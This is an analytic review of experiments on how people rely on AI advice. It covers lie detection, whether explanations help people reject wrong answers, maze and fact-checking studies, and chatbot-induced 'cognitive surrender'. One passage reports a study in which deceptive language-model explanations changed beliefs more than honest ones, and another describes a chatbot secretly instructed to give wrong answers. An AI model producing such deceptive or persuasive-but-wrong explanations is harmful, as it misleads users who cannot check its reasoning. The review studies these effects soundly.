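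People may also underestimate the machine. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's participants guessed that the algorithm's flags were right about 57% to 62% of the time, but its "split" flags were right 79% of the time and its "steal" flags 64%. The participants thought they themselves had been right about 58% to 61% of the time, which was only slightly too high. People who think a machine is about as good as they are have little reason to defer to it. In von Schenk and colleagues' study, people were more willing to buy the prediction if they believed the algorithm was better than they were.

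Loconte and colleagues used random assignment to test the effects of stated accuracy and stated confidence. People followed the model more when its stated and actual accuracy were both higher, which fits the effect of the accuracy statement in the hotel experiment. A missing accuracy figure may therefore explain some of the resistance in the other lie-detection experiments. It can't explain all of it, because people who were told the model was 89% accurate were still much less accurate than the model. The effect of stated confidence remains unclear because of how the researchers measured it.

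Von Schenk and colleagues randomised whether people could ask for the prediction, but not who asked. Choice can't explain the contrast with the hotel reviews anyway, since the judges who saw the prediction automatically had no more choice than the hotel participants. Timing has better support, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy varied it at random and found a clear effect. They suggest it also explains Kleinberg and Verschuere's result, because they think those judges read the statement before considering the machine's estimate. This is plausible, since the slider was below the text, but nobody checked what the judges looked at first.

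### How well machines detect lies now

Anyone can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a statement is a lie, but the answer is unreliable. Markowitz and Levine asked four models, including versions of GPT and Claude, to judge 700 statements from five collections. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Across 39,200 judgements, the models averaged 54.6% accuracy, about the same as people.

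Markowitz and Levine also gave the models instructions based on seven theories of deception, sometimes with passages from the research. The choice of theory hardly affected accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but it greatly affected how often the models called statements true. They called 88% of statements true under truth-default theory and 32% true under a theory based on checkable details.

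Two of the four models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024, so these results don't show what the strongest current systems can do. The models also had no labelled examples to learn from. Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which such examples helped. Accuracy in that study was nearly 80% for court testimony but only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends.

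Classifiers that learn from many labelled statements do better on material like their training data. Loconte and colleagues put their accuracy at 60% to 90%, depending on the study, and note that they transfer poorly to other kinds of lies. A classifier can score highly by learning a feature that accompanies lying only in one dataset. Kleinberg and Verschuere suspect that this happens with hotel reviews, where the program may be detecting knowledge of the hotel, which would not help it judge someone's account of a car accident. Lai and Tan themselves warned against expecting the same high accuracy for deception in general.

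A high score on one collection is therefore a poor reason for a police force or border agency to trust a detector with its own interviews. The organisation would first need to test the detector on interviews where it had established the truth by other means. Until then, an officer may well be right to doubt the program, but her own impression of who is lying is probably no better than chance.

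## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Someone who doubts a machine still has to decide which of its answers to doubt. Explanations may help, because a bad explanation could reveal that the answer is wrong.

Something like this has happened in medicine. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recall a model of patients' risk of dying from pneumonia that had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Medical experts who could see what the model had learned suspected that the pattern was spurious. The flaw was really in the model, the display showed it, and the experts knew enough about asthma to recognise it. (They were looking at the workings of the whole model, though, not at its reasons in one patient's case.)

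An imperfect explanation of a single answer can still be useful, but it has to look bad much more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Suppose there are two possible answers, a machine is right in 84 of 100 cases, and its explanations look bad for half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. A person who rejects every answer with a bad-looking explanation will catch 8 mistakes but also reject about 8 correct answers, so she will be right about as often as if she had accepted every answer.

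An experiment can't test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice if the machine is far better than its users, because explanations could raise people's scores without helping anybody catch a mistake. In the hotel task, even a random heatmap raised people's scores. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem in all eight earlier studies they compared, including the hotel experiments of 2019 and 2020. In one study, people predicted strangers' income levels with 65% accuracy alone and 73% with a machine that scored 75% by itself. In another, people's estimates of house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with help from a model that was off by $200,000.

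### People and machines of equal accuracy

Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the machine and the average person were about equally accurate. They ran studies with 1,626 people from Mechanical Turk on three tasks. One was judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, another was doing the same for book reviews, and the third was answering multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test.

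| Task | Cases | People alone, in pilot studies | Machine alone | Machine's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% | 8 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% | 8 |
| Law-school questions | 20 | 67% | 65% | 7 |

Participants earned more if they were more accurate than the machine. On the reviews, they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. They couldn't earn either bonus by just copying the machine's answers, because only 84% of those were right. They also found out after each case whether they had been right.

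Each condition had about 100 people. One group on each task worked alone, and the others all saw the machine's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The confidence group saw nothing more, while the rest also got one of these explanations:

- Reasons for one answer supported only the machine's choice. On the reviews, these were highlighted words that LIME had picked out. On the law-school questions, they were written arguments of up to two sentences.
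- Reasons for two answers also supported the runner-up. A review might have its most positive words in one colour and its most negative in another.
- Adaptive explanations gave reasons for one answer when the machine was confident and for two when it was less sure.
- Expert-written explanations came from people. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out a convincing phrase for each side, and a group saw these phrases in the adaptive format. All the explanations for the law-school questions were written by hand, because the researchers found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones.

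People working alone judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly, and people shown the machine's answer and confidence judged 89% correctly. Every assisted group achieved complementary performance on every task, unlike the groups in the earlier studies. The choice of reviews probably helped, because Bansal and colleagues left out ambiguous ones so that the correct answers would be clear, and a careful reader has a good chance of spotting a machine's mistake on an unambiguous review.

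Explanations did not add to the gain. People who saw reasons for one answer scored 88% on the beer reviews, which was not significantly different from the confidence group's 89% (p = 0.24). The result was the same on the other two tasks. People who saw reasons for two answers did no better than those who saw reasons for one.

These averages combine two opposite effects. When the machine was right, reasons for its answer generally made people more accurate than confidence alone did. When it was wrong, reasons made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law-school questions. The machine was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so the drop in accuracy on the other 8 would have to be about five times as large as the gain on the 42 to cancel it out. The average can therefore change slightly while the share of mistakes people catch changes much more. However, the split rests on very few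 cases, and a different set of eight mistakes might have given a different result.

The exception was book reviews, where people who saw reasons did about 5% better on the machine's mistakes than the confidence group. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of these mistakes were on reviews that unaided people found easy, and suggest that participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the machine less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the machine, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law-school questions.

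This can't be the only reason, since the confidence group saw the same easy mistakes. Perhaps the highlighted words made obvious mistakes even easier to notice, as designers hope they will. If so, the explanations helped with the mistakes people least needed help to catch.

### Adaptive explanations

Adaptive explanations are meant to give the case for both sides when a machine is more likely to be wrong. The machine's confidence was a good guide to when that was. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at the median confidence, about 89%. The machine was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the threshold and 18 of the 25 below it.

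People became less likely to agree with the machine when it was unsure, but their accuracy was not significantly better on any of the three tasks than when only its confidence was shown. This may be because rejecting every answer below the threshold would correct 7 mistakes but introduce 18. To do better, people need to know which 7 answers to reject, and seeing arguments for both sides does not show which ones. The switch from one set of reasons to two also gave no new warning, because everyone could already see the machine's confidence on the screen.

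Expert-written highlights did not raise accuracy significantly either, but people found them useful. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw an expert's adaptive explanations rated the machine's help as useful, compared with 57% of the confidence group.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes a different trigger, showing written reasons only when the user's trust in the machine is low. The hypothesis is that this will reduce underreliance without increasing overreliance by as much. That would be useful, but it would help people who reject too much advice, whereas the adaptive explanations of 2021 were meant for people who accept too much.

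### Written reasons for used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested one-sentence reasons from a language model. Its 240 participants, who had experience buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether the asking prices in German listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts determined the correct answers. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and was right for 75% of the listings.

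Half of the participants saw a reason with the advice. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone, next to its overall verdict. The percentages for right and wrong advice in the table are rounded.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overruled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
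| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and its parts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with a reason | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Verdict and its parts, all with reasons | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Across both displays, giving people reasons raised their acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). It did not significantly change how often they overruled wrong advice (40.0% without reasons, 37.7% with them, p = 0.52).

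The paper rightly warns against reading this as better discrimination. A significant change in one set of cases and a non-significant change in another do not show that the two changes differ, especially when the second set is only a third as large. One has to compare the changes directly. Acceptance rose by 4.7 percentage points for right advice and 2.3 points for wrong advice, a difference that could easily be chance (p was about 0.4). Treating every judgement as independent gives a rough margin of error of about seven points for the difference. The results are therefore consistent with either a useful improvement in discrimination or a small decline.

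The comparison between the first and last rows is less encouraging, because people with the fullest display accepted right advice about 10 points more often than those with the bare verdict, but also accepted wrong advice about 8 points more often. A greater willingness to agree with everything would produce nearly the same result. All four groups scored below the 75% they could have reached by copying the advice every time.

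Showing people the separate parts of the verdict changed almost nothing when the parts disagreed, for example when the photographs suggested a fair price and the technical details suggested an inflated one. Such disagreement was supposed to warn people to look more closely. When the parts agreed, showing them raised the acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the overruling of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%.

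The researchers had chosen the listings so that the verdict was right equally often whether or not its two assessments agreed. Ignoring disagreement was therefore harmless, though participants could not know this because they never learned the correct answers. Their mistake was to treat agreement as confirmation, since both assessments came from the same model, which may well get a price wrong twice for the same reason. People might learn to treat disagreement as a warning if it occurred mainly when the system was wrong, but this experiment gave them no chance to do so.

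### Averages over many experiments

Single experiments can mislead, particularly when they contain only a few wrong answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

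To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference in average performance by how much performance varies between individuals. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
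| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The better of the two, with explanations | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| The better of the two, without explanations | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

People were usually more accurate with AI than without it, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. The results depended on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone.

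Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. This fits the findings on book reviews. A person who can recognise the bird can tell that the AI has named the wrong one, with or without an explanation.

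They suggest that researchers should spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide the work. The data support this for average accuracy. But their analysis does not separate right advice from wrong, so it can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. If explanations made people accept more advice of both kinds, accuracy would rise in some experiments and fall in others, and the effects could cancel out in the average. Experiments with explanations may also differ from those without in many other ways.

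An earlier meta-analysis avoids part of this last problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that this 2022 study, by Max Schemmer and colleagues, found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's prediction had no further effect. Both meta-analyses are too early to cover explanations from the language models people use now.

### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

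Explanations written by language models may not help people reject wrong advice, because readers can't judge an answer by the quality of its argument if the arguments for wrong answers are just as good.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively a language model explained its predictions. Their 320 participants used short tables of facts to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. OpenAI's GPT-4o made its own predictions, which were right for about two thirds of the students and three quarters of the incomes. One group on each task saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot.

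Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the machine more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and weaker evidence pointed the same way for mildly persuasive explanations. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. People who saw only the prediction were noticeably better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

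Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the advice even more often and to lower their accuracy, but neither happened. The extreme explanations used exaggerated language, which participants may have found unconvincing. Participants also took longer to answer when given these explanations. A calm, reasonable paragraph seems to have been the most effective at making people agree, which is a concern because a good assistant would normally write that way.

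Persuasive explanations may have hurt the best performers, though the difference was not statistically significant. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction outscored the machine on their own cases, as did 31% of those given neutral explanations, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% of those given the two persuasive kinds.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the same people at three stages. Participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, although the explanation did not make them more accurate. The published test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so the one-point fall could easily be due to chance, but a large benefit from the explanation looks unlikely.

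The explanations in these experiments supported the model's actual answers, some of which were wrong, but nobody was trying to deceive. Deliberate deception may mislead people more effectively. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. A user can encounter deceptive explanations wherever the person who controls the system wants her to believe something false. She can't protect herself by judging whether an argument seems well made, since a deceiver will have tried to make it seem so.

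Some results are more hopeful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. In the same experiment, people were misled when the text and visual cues were both wrong, but were more likely to question the AI when the two conflicted.

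A contradiction is a useful sign of a mistake because a reader can spot it without knowing the subject. But if a model learns to write more consistently without making fewer mistakes, it will contradict itself less often when it is wrong, and its readers will be worse off.

### Would better explanations work?

The explanations may have failed partly because they were poor or hard to use, which would limit what we can learn from these studies about good ones. LIME only approximates the neural network it explains, and in a pilot study for the 2021 experiment, highlights that did not seem to match the machine's behaviour confused people. A single sentence about a used car leaves out nearly everything that went into the price. People who could not see or understand the machine's reasoning would struggle to find the flaws in it.

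The reply explains why accuracy did not improve, but it explains less well why people followed wrong advice more often on the beer reviews and the law-school questions. Someone who finds an explanation useless can ignore it, and should then do about as well as someone who never saw one. But these explanations influenced people, apparently by making the machine's answer more convincing whether or not it was right.

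People rated the expert-written explanations more highly than the automatic ones, so poor quality probably doesn't explain why they did not become significantly more accurate. Explanations were meant to help because bad answers would come with bad explanations, but the researchers deliberately wrote good explanations for wrong answers too. For the law-school questions, they took the argument for the correct choice from the preparation book and wrote arguments for the other choices in the same tone and at the same length. When the machine chose a wrong answer, participants saw a competent argument for it that was unrelated to how the machine had reached its choice.

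The law-school results come from people reading equally polished arguments for right and wrong answers, so they can't show how people would respond to explanations that revealed the machine's actual mistakes. Bansal and colleagues similarly argue that explanations should inform people, and that a method designed to produce the most convincing explanation may be the wrong choice for helping them catch errors.

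Even an accurate explanation of a model's reasoning may not be enough to help people catch its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model made its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors, because they focused on the model instead of the case. For example, a car buyer who is working out how a program weighed the mileage may not notice that the car in the photograph is missing its front bumper.

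Participants also rarely used the explanations to check the machine's reasoning. Among the comments that Bansal and colleagues sampled, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 described using them for this purpose. Some used the highlights to read the reviews faster. On the law-school questions, only 2% reported checking. The reply about usability is strongest for these questions, because a two-sentence argument for one of four answers is hard to assess without working through the question, and someone who has worked through it no longer needs the argument.

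## When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues also think the written arguments for law-school answers took too much effort to check. They make the same point about an experiment in which a machine estimated the calories in a photographed meal and listed the ingredients, since guessing and adding up the calories of each ingredient is no easier than guessing the total. They argue that explanations will reduce overreliance when checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the task.

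### Effort, reward and the choice to check

Their account comes from behavioural economics. A person can do the task alone, check the machine's answer or accept it unchecked, and she chooses, not necessarily consciously, whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. Few people send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because the harm from a mistake would outweigh the effort saved.

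Vasconcelos and colleagues set the account out in words, but a little arithmetic brings out its predictions. Suppose a right answer is worth b to a person, who believes the machine is right with probability p. Solving the task costs her effort s and checking the machine's answer costs her k, in the same units as b. If she never makes mistakes when solving or checking, her options are worth:

- accept: p·b
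- solve alone: b − s
- check, then solve if the answer is wrong: b − k − (1 − p)·s

Solving is better for her than accepting if s < (1 − p)·b, and checking is better than accepting if k < (1 − p)·(b − s).

Suppose someone is given a maze with several exits and has to find the only one she can reach from the start. A program that is right 80% of the time suggests an exit, and she earns 10 cents for a right answer. Suppose also that solving an easy maze takes effort she values at one cent, and solving a hard one takes six cents' worth. Checking a route drawn on the maze takes half a cent's worth of effort, and following the same route in words ("left, up, right") takes three cents' worth. If the program gives no route, she can only check the exit by solving the maze.

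| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check, then solve if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, route drawn | 8 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Hard maze, no route | 8 | 4 | – |
| Hard maze, route drawn | 8 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Hard maze, route in words | 8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Hard maze, no route, 50 cents | 40 | 44 | – |

These invented figures produce the account's three main predictions. On an easy maze, she catches the program's mistakes with or without a route, so the route doesn't affect overreliance. On a hard maze, she accepts the suggestion if she sees no route, but checks it if she sees one that is easy to follow. When the reward rises to 50 cents, she solves even the hard maze herself.

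A person's decision to check an answer depends on how accurate she believes the program is. If she thinks it is right 99% of the time, checking an answer worth 10 cents can gain her at most a tenth of a cent on average, so even a very easy check looks like wasted effort.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four possible exits was the true way out of a maze. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. With four answers instead of two, a person who ignores the program will match a wrong suggestion by chance only about a quarter of the time.

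The program was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes. It was right 80% of the time in most of the studies, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. When it suggested the wrong exit, its route went through a wall. Participants first did practice rounds with feedback on whether each answer was right, so they could see the program make mistakes. They got no such feedback in the main task.

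The published results are estimates from a statistical model. They only make sense as log-odds, since one interval extends to 154, so the table converts them into odds. The odds are the number of wrong exits people accept for each one they reject.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted route | On hard mazes, the route cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit to about a sixth; no clear effect on easy or medium mazes |
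| 2 | 340, half of them from Study 1 | Highlighted route or directions in words | The odds were about a fifth as high with the highlighted route, on medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from earlier studies | How obvious the route made a mistake | Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the mistake was most obvious |
| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, with or without a route | Higher pay cut the odds to about two fifths, and the route cut them to about a twelfth |
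| 5 | 76 | Credits people would give up to have the route | They gave up about 17 more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for directions in words |

For example, if half of the people without a route accepted a wrong exit on a hard maze, cutting the odds to a sixth would mean that about 15% of those with a route did. The route also raised people's final accuracy on hard mazes, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

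People given directions in words did no better at any difficulty than people given only the suggestion, even though the directions contained the same steps as the highlighted route. This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, not just whether there is an explanation. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned people to directions or the highlighted route, but they recruited the directions group later and compared it with people from Study 1.

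The evidence that routes help more on harder mazes is weaker. The estimated benefit grew with maze size, but none of the researchers' hypotheses involved directly comparing the benefit between sizes. The researchers also count the results on easy mazes as support for their prediction of no effect, but the estimate is so uncertain that the route could have multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong exit by five or divided them by almost nine.

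In Study 3, overreliance was zero in the group that saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall. The group had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. The display is also unlike anything a real program could offer, because a program that could mark its own illegal moves could detect that its answer was wrong and look for another. The result does show that people reject an answer when they can see that it is wrong.

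Study 4 gives the clearest evidence about incentives because only pay changed. Each person did half of the mazes at each pay rate. People accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate, as the account predicts, but increasing pay fiftyfold had a smaller effect than highlighting the route.

In Study 5, people repeatedly chose between 100 credits for a maze without the route and fewer credits for one with it. The lower offer fell each time they accepted it and rose each time they refused, so the final offer shows roughly what the route was worth to them. People can evidently value saved effort sensibly when asked to, but they may not make the same comparison when nobody asks.

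The researchers had tried the idea earlier on questions about Wikipedia articles, with the answer highlighted in one paragraph or in five. They stopped early because there seemed to be no large effect. They now think five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and many participants said they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. This is plausible, but the account becomes hard to refute if researchers can blame every failure afterwards on a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too difficult. They could avoid this by measuring beforehand how long people take to solve each task and to check each explanation.

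### What a route proves and highlighted words do not

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the machine's answer. It compares a good explanation to a certificate, the computer science term for extra information that makes a solution quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to find out whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

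A route through a maze is easier for a person to check than to find. To find a way out of a 50 by 50 maze, she may have to explore many dead ends among its 2,500 squares. To check a route, she only has to follow one line and see whether it crosses a wall. If a program suggests routes and is usually right, she can accept most of them after a quick check and save her effort for the rest. She and the program can therefore do better together than either would alone, even if the program is less accurate than she is.

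A route that crosses a wall is weaker evidence against an exit than a clear route is for it, because another route might still lead there. This did not matter in the experiments, because the program's route crossed a wall only when the suggested exit was wrong.

The highlighted words in Lai and Tan's experiment do not let the moderator verify whether the writer stayed at the hotel. The program marks the ten words that weighed most in its calculation, whether its label is right or wrong, so she could confirm that those words did weigh most and still not know whether the label is right. A maze route that leads to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere, but highlights on a wrongly labelled review need not contain any visible error. Better highlights would not solve this problem, because the text of a review seldom contains proof of who wrote it.

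The route would be just as useful if the program had found it by luck. Fok and Weld therefore consider it largely irrelevant to decision-making whether an explanation faithfully describes how the machine reached its answer, though they accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a model.

A cited passage falls between these two cases. If a program answers a factual question and quotes a sentence containing the answer from a reliable encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer in seconds. In fact-checking, she can check almost as quickly whether a passage supports the program's verdict, but she still has to find out whether the passage is true and whether the program has left out others that contradict it. That may take as much work as checking the claim from scratch.

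Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. In 21 others, explanations did not allow verification and there was no complementary performance. The remaining three, including the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, showed complementary performance, but people did just as well when they saw only the machine's answer and confidence.

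The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were available, and some were hard to classify. For example, they count written reasons for answers about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment, but interactive written reasons for a similar task as verifiable in another. A better test would have people who did not know the results sort the explanations.

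Checking an answer also exercises only part of independent judgement. A person who follows a highlighted route through a maze can reject a wrong exit, but she gets no practice at finding the way out herself.

### Evidence and written explanations in fact-checking

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested the middle case. They asked 208 people recruited online to assess a mid-sized language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The model had judged each claim true or false based on two documents. Participants saw its verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open both documents on the same screen.

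One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The program labelled this false. One of the documents explained that the claim came from a misquotation. According to the original passage, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A reader could check the verdict against that document in about a minute.

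The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Along with the program's verdict and certainty, one group saw written reasons for the verdict, and another saw written reasons for the certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. For each claim, participants had five minutes to choose between using the program's prediction and doing more research. Half of the predictions were wrong.

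| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Used right predictions | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong predictions | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. This difference fits the cost-benefit account, since opening a document on the same screen takes less effort than following a link. But the studies used different tasks, and participants in this one had little to do except read.

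People who saw written reasons opened fewer documents, probably because the reasons served as summaries and made further reading less useful. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the predictions (p = 0.16), and there was no sign that either kind of reasons made people better or worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

If we count using a right prediction or declining a wrong one as the appropriate choice, people chose appropriately 68% of the time with reasons for the verdict, 70% with reasons for the certainty and 69% without reasons. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 50%. The experiment did not measure whether people judged the claims correctly, since "do more research" is not a verdict.

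Participants used correct predictions about 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones, a much larger gap than in the hotel experiments. Warren and colleagues attribute this gap to the evidence, which participants named as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other basis. However, every group could open the documents, so the experiment does not show how people would have done without them. The gap may be larger only because the claims were easier to judge than hotel reviews.

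The evidence also did not stop people from relying on the certainty score, even though the researchers had chosen claims for which certainty was unrelated to whether the prediction was right. People used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

The documents also did not name their sources, which some participants said made them hard to trust fully. These participants looked for other signs of reliability, particularly statistics. A program that quoted a dubious page full of figures might therefore persuade people who believed they were checking its answers.

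In an early trial of the experiment, the first three people had to decide whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. They often read the documents and ignored the program, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to get people to engage with it. Readers who have the evidence and enough time may not need the program's verdict.

### Reasoning questions with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

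In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) believe that many people do not check AI answers because they have stopped thinking about the question. They call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from deliberately delegating part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

Their participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

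Participants with AI access could ask a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In Study 1, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 could use it. Those with access opened it on a little over half of the questions.

Study 3 tested the effects of payment and feedback on 450 people online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The other group got neither payment nor feedback. For comparison, everyone answered one question without the chatbot.

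| | Study 1 | Study 3, no bonus or feedback | Study 3, bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers followed | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

The accuracy figures for the chatbot include questions where people could have opened it but did not. The following rates cover only questions where they opened it.

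In Study 1, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 points (15 in the abstract) when the chatbot was wrong. Access also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who were given more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

People who opened the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers, but many of them would have given the same answer anyway, since these were the mistakes people usually make on those questions. If those who opened it would otherwise have been right 45.8% of the time, the published figures imply that they were right about 19% of the time when it was wrong. On that assumption, out of 100 cases in which the chatbot gave people a wrong answer, it led them to get about 27 wrong that they would otherwise have got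 right. In most of the other 53 or so cases in which they followed it, they would have been wrong without it.

Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the match between a person's final answer and the chatbot's alone. Across all the studies, people gave the chatbot's answer in 73% of the cases in which the chatbot they consulted was wrong. Shaw and Nave classify all of these cases as surrender, but some of those people may have thought hard and fallen for the tempting answer themselves.

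With bonuses and feedback, people followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers instead of 80.0%. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers grew from 8 points to 35, so they became much better at telling them apart. (The paper puts 238 people in the group with bonuses and 212 in the other, but its standard errors and a later count for the bonus group suggest that the two numbers are the wrong way round.)

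The group with bonuses and feedback probably followed fewer wrong answers because they got better at the questions. Without the chatbot, their error rate was 22 points lower than the other group's, almost exactly the difference in how often the two groups followed wrong answers. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy by 19 points compared with working alone, and lowered the other group's by 12 points. So there is no sign that bonuses and feedback protected people from the chatbot's influence, except by making them reason better.

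The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so it is also impossible to tell which one worked. A bonus makes a right answer worth more, while feedback can help people solve the questions and also shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes.

### Do people weigh the choice at all?

The maze experiments fit the cost-benefit account fairly well. People accepted fewer wrong exits when checking was easier and when a right answer paid more. The chatbot experiments are harder to reconcile with it, because answers to questions like the bat-and-ball one take very little effort to check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone weighing a few seconds of arithmetic against a real chance of error should have done the sum.

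Perhaps people did weigh the choice but badly overestimated the chatbot. Participants in the maze studies had practised with a program that sometimes made mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants knew of no particular reason to doubt the chatbot, and in the first two studies nobody told them when it had misled them. If they thought it was nearly always right, even an easy check would have seemed pointless. Consistent with this, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the program less used the evidence more often. Both findings are only correlations.

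People may also not have thought to check, because the chatbot's wrong answer had already occurred to them. The account includes the effort of checking, but a person also has to suspect that the answer might be wrong. This would help explain why people in the maze studies still accepted some wrong exits when a highlighted route visibly crossed a wall, but stopped accepting them when the route turned blue.

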